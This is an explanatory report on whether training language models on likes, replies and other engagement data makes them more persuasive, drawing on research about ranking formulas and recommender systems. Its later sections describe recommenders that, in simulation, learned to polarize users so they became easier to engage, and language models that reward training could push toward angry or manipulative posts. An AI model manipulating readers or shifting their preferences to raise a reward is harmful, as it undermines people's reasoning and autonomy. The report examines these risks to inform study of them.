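# Does training on engagement and emotional reaction data make language models more persuasive?

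## Reaction data, persuasion and the steps between them

Reaction data are online platforms' records of how people respond to content: likes, replies, shares, clicks, viewing time, and the feelings people express in comments. Platforms use them to decide what to show each person next. Researchers have also begun to use them to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model trained on millions of messages, each paired with the response it drew, might learn which wording influences people.

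The number of likes a post gets can be a poor measure of how persuasive it is. A post can collect thousands of likes without changing anyone's mind.

### What platforms record

Developers can retrieve the number of likes, replies, reposts, quotes, bookmarks and views for any public post on X, formerly Twitter, but the company tracks more than that. The notes to its ranking code (X, 2026) list fifteen actions that its model predicts for each user and post, including clicking, expanding a photo, pausing over the post, following the author, blocking the author and reporting the post.

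Facebook has seven emoji reactions (Like, Love, Care, Haha, Wow, Sad and Angry), according to Buffer, a company that makes social media management tools. YouTube shows how often viewers replayed each part of a video. Comments can also show emotion, but a person or a program must first read them and judge whether the writer was pleased or angry.

Engagement signals involve different amounts of choice. Writing a reply takes effort, but viewing time builds up even when people dislike what they see. *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, a Knight First Amendment Institute commentary on the code Twitter released in 2023, warned that ranking by viewing time favors content "that people can't help rubbernecking" but would never share.

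In its developer documentation, X gives the full record of a post that the company's own account for developers made on New Year's Eve 2019. In shortened form it looks like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Text | "We believe the best future version of our API will come from…" |
| Author | Account 2244994945 |
| Time | 31 December 2019, 19:26:16 |
| Topics detected | New Year's Eve, holidays, Twitter |
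| Likes | 38 |
| Reposts | 7 |
| Replies | 3 |
| Quotes | 1 |
| Bookmarks | 2 |
| Impressions (views) | 1,250 |

The top four rows describe the post. The counts below them are the labels, meaning the answers a model can learn to predict.

Researchers train a language model on such a record by writing it out as text. Khandelwal, Agrawal and colleagues did this with posts from company accounts in *Large Content and Behavior Models to Understand, Simulate, and Optimize Content* (2023). One of their examples is a tweet from the drug company Pfizer announcing a grant for medical education. The model receives the account name, the date, the tweet and a description of the attached image, and predicts whether the tweet will get high or low likes. The correct answer is "This tweet has low likes". The researchers also gave the model the label and the image description and had it write the tweet. The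 same record can therefore be used to train a model to predict reactions or to write posts intended to get a particular reaction.

### How reactions enter a language model

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. This training text contains little data on how people reacted to it. Khandelwal and colleagues point out that the major text collections include posts from public forums but leave out how many likes, shares and replies those posts received.

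Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset. That dataset can include reaction data as written labels, like the one on the Pfizer tweet. A developer can also use reaction data to select the dataset, by training only on posts that did well, without including the numbers themselves.

A reward model is a separate model that scores a message by estimating how well people will respond to it. Developers can train it on pairs of posts in which one post got more likes than the other.

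In reinforcement learning, the language model writes many messages, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring messages more likely. The language model can end up writing text that is very different from anything people have posted and scores highly only because of the reward model's errors.

Best-of-n selection is simpler. The language model writes n versions of a message, say sixteen, and the system sends the one that the reward model scores highest. The language model is unchanged and learns nothing from reaction data, so if a chatbot gets more replies with this method, the whole gain comes from the selection step.

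### Four outcomes

Suppose a charity has two drafts of an appeal for a cholera clinic. A model may correctly predict that the draft with a photograph of a named child will get more likes, yet write something flat when asked for a third draft. Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024) test prediction and writing separately in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, and call the two skills "simulative" and "generative".

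Suppose the model's draft collects 2,000 likes. Many may come from people who felt very little but wanted to show support for a good cause. Causing a feeling is a separate outcome from getting a like, and likes are weak evidence of it. The charity would learn more by asking readers how they felt or by reading their comments.

Readers who do feel sad may still not donate. Some will doubt that the money would reach the clinic, and others already give elsewhere. People can also change their beliefs without changing what they do, or take an easy action but not a harder one. In the public policy experiments that Google DeepMind researchers ran for *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), talking to an AI model made people more willing to sign a petition but had no clear effect on donations.

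The outcomes also don't always occur in this order. A plain appeal with a bank account number might get twelve likes and still bring in money, because people can donate without liking the post. Low engagement is therefore poor evidence that a message failed to persuade.

Measuring the last outcome requires a control group. If 6% of the people who saw the appeal gave money, and 4% of similar people who did not see it also gave, the appeal's persuasive effect is the difference, 2 percentage points, which is calculated without using the 2,000 likes.

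### Persuasion and manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues use "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does, and they divide it into rational persuasion and manipulation. An appeal can raise donations through either. Rational persuasion is open about its goal and relies on relevant facts and sound reasons. It leaves the person room to reflect, and it succeeds only if the evidence holds up when they examine it. Manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting the facts. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is one form of manipulation.

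These definitions build on *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024). El-Sayed and colleagues also borrow the ethicist J. S. Blumenthal-Barby's distinction between manipulation that bypasses reason, operating outside the person's awareness, and manipulation that counters reason, by stirring a feeling or desire that the person notices but that pulls against their considered judgment. Many philosophers hold that manipulation has to be intentional, but El-Sayed and colleagues leave intention out of their definition of manipulative AI output and look at how the output is likely to influence its reader. This is helpful for models trained on likes, which could end up writing manipulative text without anyone intending it.

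An emotional appeal can be either rational persuasion or manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that good deliberation takes relevant emotions into account. If cholera is killing children in a district, sadness is a fitting response to the facts, and an appeal that causes it may be rational persuasion. An appeal that causes sadness over an invented child, or panic over an invented midnight deadline, is manipulation.

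Turning this into a rule that raters can apply is harder. Akbulut and colleagues count an appeal to fear as manipulative when it exaggerates a real danger or makes one up. Their definition of an appeal to guilt has no such condition. It covers making people feel that they act badly by failing to do something, which, read literally, would include a truthful charity appeal. Real conversations also mix the two forms. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and shames the client about their body in the same session, and they concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice.

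Likes for the truthful appeal and the invented one are recorded identically, so a model trained on engagement counts cannot use them to distinguish the two kinds of influence.

### Why raw counts mislead

Raw counts are an unreliable guide even to which wording draws more engagement, most obviously because they also depend on audience size. *Analyzing Social Media Engagement of Computer Science Conferences* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.95 (1 would be perfect) between followers and likes across conference accounts on X. A model trained on such counts might mostly learn to recognize large accounts.

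Engagement also varies with the community and the timing of a post. Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Text Variation on User Engagement in Cross-Platform Content Sharing*, studied Reddit posts that shared YouTube videos. In the forum r/videos, the average score was 305.9 and the median was 1.0, so a small number of posts accounted for nearly all the engagement. In r/kpop, a forum for Korean pop music, the median was 52. Scores also varied with the hour and the day of the week, and generally increased with the video's popularity.

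The platform's own ranking also affects which posts people react to. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's front page and asked which posts they would like to read more about. Each screenshot had ten posts, rotated so that different people saw the same post in different positions. Moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth place cut the odds of someone choosing it by about 40%. People rated the post's relevance, trustworthiness and quality about the same in every position, and they rarely named position as a reason for their choice. *Paper Skygest* (2026) also reports strong position effects on likes and reposts in a live feed on the social network Bluesky.

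Platforms rank posts higher when they predict people will engage with them, and higher-ranked posts then get more engagement, so a like count partly reflects the platform's earlier prediction.

Dividing likes by views corrects some of this. The post in the record above got 38 likes from 1,250 impressions, or 3.0%. It was a reply to a post the same account made in the same second, which got half as many likes but a higher rate, with 19 from 430 impressions, or 4.4%. The correction is rough, because X counts repeat views by the same person as separate impressions and the total does not identify the viewers. Many datasets have no information about exposure at all. The tweet dataset used in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) does not include which users saw a tweet, so the researchers had to simulate exposure.

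### Matched pairs

A better remedy is to compare each post with a near twin. Tan, Lee and Pang (2014), in *The effect of wording on message propagation*, noticed that Twitter users often posted the same link twice with different wording. Each such pair holds the author and the topic fixed. Three of their examples show why this is useful:

| Account | Retweets, first wording | Retweets, second wording |
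|---|---|---|
| natlsecuritycnn | 5 | 29 |
| ABC | 46 | 27 |
| cactus_music | 2 | 13 |

ABC's weaker tweet has about twice the raw count of cactus_music's stronger one (27 versus 13), but that gap mostly reflects who posted them. Wording is a much more plausible explanation for the gaps within each account's pair, which are 13 versus 2 for cactus_music and 46 versus 27 for ABC.

To check how much wording could explain, Tan and colleagues also collected 632,000 pairs of tweets that were identical except for spacing. If only wording mattered, both tweets in a pair should get the same number of retweets. The results came close to this when the author had more than 5,000 followers and posted the second tweet within 12 hours of the first, with a correlation of 0.853 between the two retweet counts. For the remaining pairs, the correlation was only 0.305. The researchers therefore kept only pairs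 that met both conditions and dropped those with similar wording or similar retweet counts, which left 11,404 of the initial 1.77 million pairs.

The remaining differences between the paired tweets were subtle. People shown a pair picked the more successful tweet 61.3% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers' best program was right 65.6% of the time on pairs it had not seen before.

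The method is weaker now than it was in 2014, when Twitter showed tweets in strict chronological order and Tan and colleagues had no ranking system to account for. X now ranks its main feed, so two posts by one author can reach very different audiences. The two New Year's Eve posts have the same author and timestamp, but one had almost three times as many impressions. Later researchers have also matched tweets more loosely. Singh and colleagues allow up to 45 days between two tweets and treat the difference in likes as a difference in persuasiveness.

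Social ties also complicate reaction data. *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* (2026), a study of the Russian network VKontakte, could not fully separate the influence of friends from their tendency to be alike and to come across the same things elsewhere. The study also had no record of what users' feeds had contained. Even a perfectly matched pair would show only which wording people passed on, not whether anyone believed it.

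### What a clean test would need

To find out whether reaction data makes a model more persuasive, an experimenter would have to vary the training and then measure the effect on people. The experimenter could start with three copies of one pretrained model and fine-tune them all on the same posts, drawn from matched pairs.

The first copy receives each post with its true label, "high likes" or "low likes". The second receives the same posts with shuffled labels, where a coin toss decides which post in each pair gets "high likes". The third receives no labels.

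The copy without labels is included because the posts themselves could make a model more persuasive, for example if professional marketers wrote them, regardless of how many likes they got. The copy with shuffled labels is included because a "high likes" tag may change how a model writes even when the tag is meaningless. Only an advantage of true labels over shuffled ones would show that the reactions carried useful information. Every pair contains one "high" and one "low", so neither labeled copy can use the labels to work out which accounts are famous.

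Each copy then writes messages of the same length on the same issues. The two copies trained with labels are asked for "high likes". Fact-checkers check the messages, since a model might be more persuasive because it makes things up.

In the last step, the experimenter randomly assigns people to read a message from one of the three copies or a text on an unrelated subject, and asks for their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after. Akbulut and colleagues measured beliefs this way and then gave participants a chance to act on them. A clean test should also include that chance to act. Their control group read cards that argued for one side, which is a sensible baseline for judging what conversation adds. The unrelated text is a better baseline here because it shows how far views drift without any argument.

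If readers moved 6 points on average after messages from the true-label copy, 5 points after messages from each of the other two copies, and not at all after the unrelated text, all three copies would be persuasive, and the reaction data would account for 1 of the 6 points. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the experimenter would need about 6,300 readers per group for an 80% chance of detecting that 1-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. Each copy would also have to contribute many different messages, because otherwise one unusually persuasive message could determine the result.

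## What recommender systems learned from engagement

Recommender systems are the programs that choose which posts, videos or articles each person sees. Social media companies have trained them on reaction data for more than a decade, much longer than anyone has trained language models on it. Their record shows which posts are shown more when a company ranks by expected reactions, and how much the resulting feeds change people. It cannot show whether reaction data makes a writer more persuasive, because a recommender only chooses among existing posts.

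### How a ranking score works

In August 2026 X released the code for its "For You" feed, including the weights in its ranking formula, according to a TechCrunch report that Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reproduces. Each time someone opens the feed, the software gathers a few thousand candidate posts. For each one, a model predicts how likely this particular viewer is to like it, reply to it, repost it, report it and so on. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author read the code with the help of AI, counts about sixty predictions per post, many more than the fifteen actions in X's own notes. The software multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

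score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

The model learns the probabilities from reaction data. People at the company choose the weights.

In the August code a like had a weight of 0.5, a repost about 1 and a reply about 5, as Social Media Today reports from a Business Insider analysis. Suppose two posts compete for a place in one person's feed. One explains how to get a refund for a canceled train, and the other insults everyone who voted for that person's party. With invented probabilities, the scores work out like this:

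| Action | Weight | Refund post: probability | Refund post: points | Insult: probability | Insult: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 12% | 0.060 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Repost | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.5% | 0.025 | 4% | 0.200 |
| Total | | | 0.105 | | 0.230 |

The viewer is three times as likely to like the refund post as the insult and twice as likely to repost it, but the insult scores more than twice as high. Nearly all of the insult's score comes from the chance of an angry reply. If a reply had the same weight as a like, the refund post would score higher, at 0.083 to 0.050. Raising only the weight on replies above about 1.4 puts the insult first.

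The formula also has large negative weights, including -59 for a mute and -234 for a report. If the model predicts a one-in-a-thousand chance that the viewer will report the insult, the post loses 0.234 points and ends up just below zero. JOPR explains that the weights multiply predictions about one viewer, and that the formula never counts the reports a post has already received. Some users were therefore wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. The insult can still score well with people who would argue with it but wouldn't report it.

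The system then adjusts the summed score in several ways. For example, posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75% of their score, which would leave the insult still ahead, with a score of 0.173.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that the reply prediction had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", meaning posts that provoke anger to get attention. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Bier as saying that X had since given the reply prediction a "15x boost" on friends' posts, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, though no published measurements support that figure. JOPR found that the code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when two people follow each other, which makes the weight four times as large. Because places in a feed are limited, raising the weight for friends' posts can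 push down ragebait from strangers.

X keeps changing these weights. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an AI-assisted reading of a release from after 24 November 2026, gives a like a weight of 0.708 and reports that the penalty for "not interested" grew from -43.2 in August to -55.72. X has also added labels for posts that try to attract replies, and according to its notes, predicted replies to those posts no longer count. Mick could not confirm that this rule is live because one switch is missing from the public code. Even if it is, the label might miss an insult that doesn't ask for a reply.

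### Facebook's weights in 2018

Facebook's experience shows what can happen to the posts themselves after a company changes its weights. In January 2018 it began to rank its News Feed by "meaningful social interactions". Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, described the point system from internal documents that the Wall Street Journal had reviewed:

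| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment needed only about five words to count as "significant", according to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN article on the same leaked documents. Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for how close the person responding was to the person who posted, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A five-word insult from a stranger therefore earned a post 9 points, while a stranger's like earned it 0.3.

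Facebook settled on these weights in just over a month. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also ran experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. The weights therefore partly reflected which reactions kept people posting. Jenna Burrell of the research organization Data & Society told Metz that the internal note did not mention asking users about the content of posts.

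Publishers noticed the effects within months. Jonah Peretti, then chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking favored divisive material. Hagey and Horwitz report that his example was a BuzzFeed list of remarks that nearly all white people had supposedly made. It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. In Poland, one political party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Facebook's own researchers concluded that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts toward outrage.

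Most of this evidence is testimony from people with a stake in the outcome. BuzzFeed's traffic, for example, had fallen by 13%. There was also no way to observe how Polish politics would have developed under the old ranking.

The history of Facebook's angry emoji provides stronger evidence. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that the site's ranking algorithm counted an angry reaction as five likes in 2017, four in 2018, one and a half in 2020 and then zero in September 2020. People used the angry emoji much less than the like, with 429 million angry reactions a week against 63 billion likes. But company data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or abuse. Mark Zuckerberg had encouraged people to use the emoji to show that they disliked something, although each use made Facebook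 show more posts of that kind.

After Facebook cut the angry emoji's weight to zero, the data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook stayed the same. Facebook also raised the weights for "love" and "sad" and stopped counting one-character comments in the same round of changes, so the angry emoji change may not account for the whole result. Still, the result suggests that Facebook could have stopped treating anger as approval years earlier with little loss of user activity.

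### What draws reactions

Giving replies or shares a high weight would do no harm if helpful posts drew the most of them. Studies have found that the kind of post that draws the most reactions depends on the type of reaction.

In *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (2012), Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman tracked which of nearly 7,000 New York Times articles made the newspaper's most-emailed list. They adjusted for where and how long each article appeared on the home page. Positive articles made the list more often than negative ones. They also looked at arousal, meaning how strongly an emotion stirs people to act. Articles one standard deviation higher in anger had 34% higher odds of making the list, and those one standard deviation higher in awe had 30% higher odds. Sadness, which tends to leave people passive, lowered the odds. In follow-up experiments, they varied how much emotion a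 story evoked and found the same pattern in people's willingness to share it.

William Brady and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, analyzed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted words that carry both emotion and moral judgment, such as "blame" and "shame". Each additional word was associated with about 20% more retweets, which would compound to about 73% more for a tweet with three such words than for one with none.

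That result is less secure than its fame suggests, because the researchers observed tweets rather than running an experiment. In *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks* (2021), Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn applied the same analysis to other sets of tweets and got inconsistent results. They also showed that the method could produce an absurd "XYZ contagion", in which tweets seemed to spread because they contained the letters X, Y and Z.

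*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson et al., 2023) used data from experiments by the website Upworthy, which wrote several headlines for the same story and showed them to random groups of visitors. The archive held about 105,000 versions, with 5.7 million clicks from 370 million views. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% in relative terms, which would take Upworthy's overall rate from roughly 1.54 clicks per 100 views to 1.58. These tests hold the story and the audience fixed, which the matched pairs of tweets in the previous section do only approximately. However, two headlines can still differ in more than one word.

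Robertson and colleagues also found that sad words raised clicks and that angry words had no clear effect, nearly the reverse of the pattern in emailed articles. One possible reason is that clicking is private, whereas emailing an article reveals something about the sender. Training a model on clicks could therefore make it use more sad language, while training it on shares could have the opposite effect.

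Which posts draw engagement also depends on language and culture. *AraEngage* (Ibrahim, Dalloua and colleagues, 2026) studied 10,000 Arabic news posts on Facebook and found that positive posts drew more engagement relative to a page's followers. Religious expressions were the strongest predictor. Love made up 57% of the emoji reactions other than likes, while anger was rare. The study is observational, and posts from one page could appear in both the training and test data. Still, it gives little reason to expect that a model trained on Arabic news posts would learn to write angry ones.

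### What feeds amplify and what users want

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the tweets that Twitter's ranked feed showed about 800 users in February 2023 with those they would have seen in chronological order. Among political tweets, 62% in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility toward the other political side, compared with 38%. Users said the ranked political tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents. They slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, but did not prefer its political tweets.

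The ranking accounts for the difference of 8 to 10 points. More than half of the political tweets were angry before any ranking, so the software amplified existing anger.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (August 2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues connect this more closely to replies. They asked 715 American X users about 19 personal values, such as tolerance and humility, and collected their feeds through a browser extension. The accounts that users followed generally posted things that fitted the users' values, but posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to enter the "For You" feed.

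In the interactions that Epstein and colleagues recorded, people mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with. Their behavior departed from their values in replies, which made up only 6.8% of the interactions. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes the finding more broadly, as a tendency to engage with content that people disagree with, but Epstein, speaking to 404 Media, limited it to replies.

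This matches the worked example, where a rare action with a high weight outweighs a common one. The study can't show that the weight caused this pattern, because the researchers only observed feeds, and they collected them in the fall of 2024, almost two years before X released the August code. The effect was stronger among Democrats, and Epstein does not know whether this is because they argue more or because X has more right-wing content.

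A feed ranked by what people say they want would look quite different from one ranked by engagement. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment in which users chose the values they wanted to see and a language model scored each post for those values. The resulting order did not correlate with that of the users' engagement feeds. However, people may describe nobler tastes than they have. Milli and colleagues also found that ranking by stated preference reduced hostile posts but might narrow feeds to the user's own side.

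### What feeds do to their readers

The best-known experiment found a very small effect. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014), Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock reported that Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week in January 2012. For some users, it hid some of their friends' posts that contained positive words, and for others, some that contained negative words. People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand. This effect, 0.02 standard deviations, was detectable only because the sample was so large. The researchers measured the words people typed, which may not match how they felt.

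Several later experiments measured political attitudes directly. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues moved randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw a considerably different mix of content, but their political polarization and knowledge did not change detectably.

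This null result has two weaknesses. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in a 2024 letter to *Science* that Facebook had taken emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so the comparison group did not see the usual feed. The experiment also changed what individuals saw without changing what others wrote. If the Polish party was right that ranking had made its posts more negative, users with a chronological feed would have seen those negative posts too.

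Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) changed a narrower part of the feed in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, a browser extension rearranged the X feeds of 1,256 users. A language model picked out posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms, and the extension moved them down for some users and up for others. People who saw fewer hostile posts felt about 2 points warmer toward the opposing party on a scale of 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt about 2 points colder. The Facebook experiment may have found no effect because turning off a whole ranking system changes many things at once, and some of their effects cancel out.

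*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Germain Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment on X, which randomly assigned about 5,000 American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the ranked feed became more engaged, and their opinions on some current issues, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump, became more conservative. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not reverse this shift. Neither switch had a significant effect on party identification or on hostility between the parties.

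Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed introduced users to conservative activists, and many users kept following them after the ranking was turned off. The feed changed beliefs over weeks, through hundreds of posts by many authors, so no single post had to be especially persuasive.

### Whether a recommender gains by changing its users

In these experiments, the change in attitudes was a by-product. Some researchers argue that a recommender could learn to produce such changes systematically, because people with certain tastes are easier to engage than others.

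Suppose a person responds to 50% of gardening posts and 30% of political fights, and each fight they see raises the second figure by 10 percentage points, up to 80%. A system trained only to get a response to the next post will always show gardening. The two strategies tie at five posts, but over ten, gardening yields 5 expected responses and fights yield 6.5 (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 5 × 0.8). A system trained on the ten-post total would therefore learn to show fights, and the person would end up responding to 80% of them instead of 30%, even if nobody at the company intended this.

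In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh trained a recommender with reinforcement learning to choose political content for simulated users. It consistently learned to polarize them with its early recommendations and then show them content that suited their new views.

Recommenders trained only to predict the next click may still shift their users' tastes. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike simulated recommenders that learned only to predict immediate clicks. They then added an outer loop that ran several copies side by side and periodically replaced the weaker copies with the stronger ones. A copy that happened to shift its users toward more predictable tastes performed better and survived. The simulated users changed faster with the outer loop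 than without it.

X's published score is short-term, since it adds up predicted actions on a single post. But employees at these companies also choose the weights in such scores, and they can use longer-term outcomes to do so. Facebook chose its 2018 weights partly by predicting how much people would post later, and it tracked the number of daily users when it judged the results. Weights that gradually made people more argumentative could score well on both measures.

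Micah Carroll and colleagues (2022) proposed a remedy in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They trained a model to predict, before deployment, how a new recommender would change users' preferences, and penalized recommenders that pushed preferences outside a range of "safe shifts". In simulation, this prevented the manipulative strategies and still produced engagement. However, someone has to decide which shifts are safe, since a recommender can also change preferences in harmless ways, such as by introducing someone to opera.

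All three papers simulate users whose tastes change according to rules the researchers wrote. They show that the incentive exists if people's tastes can be changed in this way and if training or selection rewards later engagement, but they don't show that any real platform has learned to exploit it. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues supports the premise that a feed can change what people seek out, but it gives no evidence that X's system chose posts because they would have this effect. Epstein and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which angry replies bring users more posts to be angry about, but this can happen without any change in the users' values.

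### From choosing posts to writing them

The scoring problem also applies to language models. Best-of-n selection is a small recommender that chooses among drafts from one model. If its reward model scores a reply ten times as high as a like, the system tends to send the draft that starts an argument. Reinforcement learning also trains the model to write such drafts more often.

Training would also remove a delay that slowed the effect on social media. X's software can only show insults that people have already written. On Facebook, publishers and parties had to notice what was working and decide to produce more of it, and some were reluctant. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that they tried not to attack their opponents so harshly, but in the end "you use what works". A language model doesn't hold back in this way during training unless its developers design it to.

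Other findings about recommender systems apply poorly to language models. A recommender uses one viewer's history to predict how that viewer will react, whereas a model trained on public like counts learns how an unidentified crowd reacts. The insult in the worked example scored well because the viewer supported the party it attacked. A language model would need information about its reader to tailor its writing as precisely.

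Popular posts may also be poor training data for language models. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) found that further pretraining on short, popular tweets lowered models' scores on reasoning tests, though they did not test persuasion.

Whether training rewards a model for changing users' preferences depends on how the developer collects the data. Fine-tuning a model once on old posts doesn't reward it for changing its readers, because the likes in the training data are already fixed. A company does create that incentive when it trains a chatbot on whether its own users come back the next day.

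## Pretraining on popular posts

Language models learn from human reactions before anyone fine-tunes them on likes, because pretraining text includes many complaints, jokes and arguments that people wrote in response to someone else. Developers have also used popularity to choose which text to include.

### Replies without counts

Khandelwal and colleagues point out that public text collections leave out likes and shares, and give the Enron emails as an example. A model trained on these roughly 600,000 messages from the energy company can learn how office emails usually read, but not which emails people opened or how long they spent on them, because the collection doesn't include that data.

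Replies often remain in the training data as ordinary text. *StarCoder* (2023), the technical report on a model that writes computer code, describes training on discussions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. Each discussion starts with its title, followed by the comments in order, with a placeholder such as "username_1" replacing each author's name. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), the report on the model's successor, also lists markers that show which earlier comment a reviewer was answering.

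Suppose a discussion opens with a complaint that an update deleted someone's files, and the program's author answers "Works fine for me". A model that predicts the next comment well will give an angry reply a higher probability after this answer than after an apology. The model has learned something about what makes people angry, although nobody labeled any comment as angry.

But the model learns only about the people who replied. Epstein and colleagues found that replies on X were rare and matched people's values less well than likes and reposts did. A model that learned about reactions only from replies would probably predict more hostility than most readers feel.

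Xing and colleagues calculate that social and user-generated text makes up about 17% of the Pile, a large public collection that developers have used for pretraining.

### Popularity as a filter

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 GB of internet text. OpenAI collected this text from web pages that people had linked to on Reddit. OpenWebText2's *WebText Background* explains that OpenAI used links from posts up to December 2017 that had a score of at least 3. The score, or karma, comes from users' votes for and against a post. OpenAI treated this threshold as a rough sign that Reddit users had got something out of the page, such as information or a laugh.

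GPT-2 was trained on the linked pages, without the scores. The cutoff was also low, so it did more to filter out ignored links than to select viral ones. Its effect would have varied between forums. In the posts Hu and colleagues studied, a cutoff of 3 would remove more than half from r/videos but less than half from r/kpop.

*DataComp-LM* (2024) used votes less directly. It trained a small classifier to recognize high-quality web pages. Some of the good examples were questions from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, each joined to the answer with the most karma. The other good examples came from a synthetic collection of instructions and responses, and the bad ones were pages from the general web. *DataComp-LM* then used the classifier to score a whole web crawl and kept the top-scoring pages, so votes on one forum could affect which pages from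 across the web a model was trained on.

*GneissWeb* (2025) used this classifier to help build another corpus, and *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) includes it among its reference methods. The classifier's training data left out the answers that got fewer votes, so it could not learn why one answer did better than another. It may mostly recognize pages that read like a question and a clear answer.

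Filtering by popularity can also backfire. GitHub users can star a project, much as they might like a post. In *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) trained models only on code from projects with at least five stars, expecting it to be better code. These models were significantly worse at turning written descriptions into working programs. The filter had cut the data by 69%, from 268 GB to 83 GB, so the models may have suffered from a lack of variety rather than from anything wrong with popular code. Developers still filter by stars. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes a corpus of 74 million code changes, all from projects with at least 100 stars that also met minimums for activity and upkeep.

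### Writing the score beside the text

A model trained only on popular text cannot compare it with unpopular text, so developers can instead train on both and label each text by popularity. StarCoder's developers did this with GitHub stars. They sorted the star counts into five groups (0, 1–10, 10–100, 100–1,000 and over 1,000) and put the group's label before the code in a random 20% of files, so that the model would also work without the label. A user can then put the top group's label before a request and get code that resembles the code in popular projects.

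Whether a label comes before or after the text determines what the model learns. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi et al., 2025) tested both positions with labels other than like counts. A model learns to write text that fits the label if the label comes first, and to predict the label from the text if it comes last. Putting like counts before posts would therefore train a model to write posts that fit a given count, while putting them after would train it to predict reactions.

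When asked for a popular post, such a model imitates the posts that did well. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 posts about a train strike are angry, and that 3 of the angry posts and 9 of the 900 calm ones are labeled "high likes". A quarter of the posts with that label are then angry. A model that has learned these frequencies will write an angry post 10% of the time without a label and 25% of the time after "high likes". Reinforcement learning that rewarded the label would push the model much further, toward writing angry posts every time, because an angry post is three times as likely to get it.

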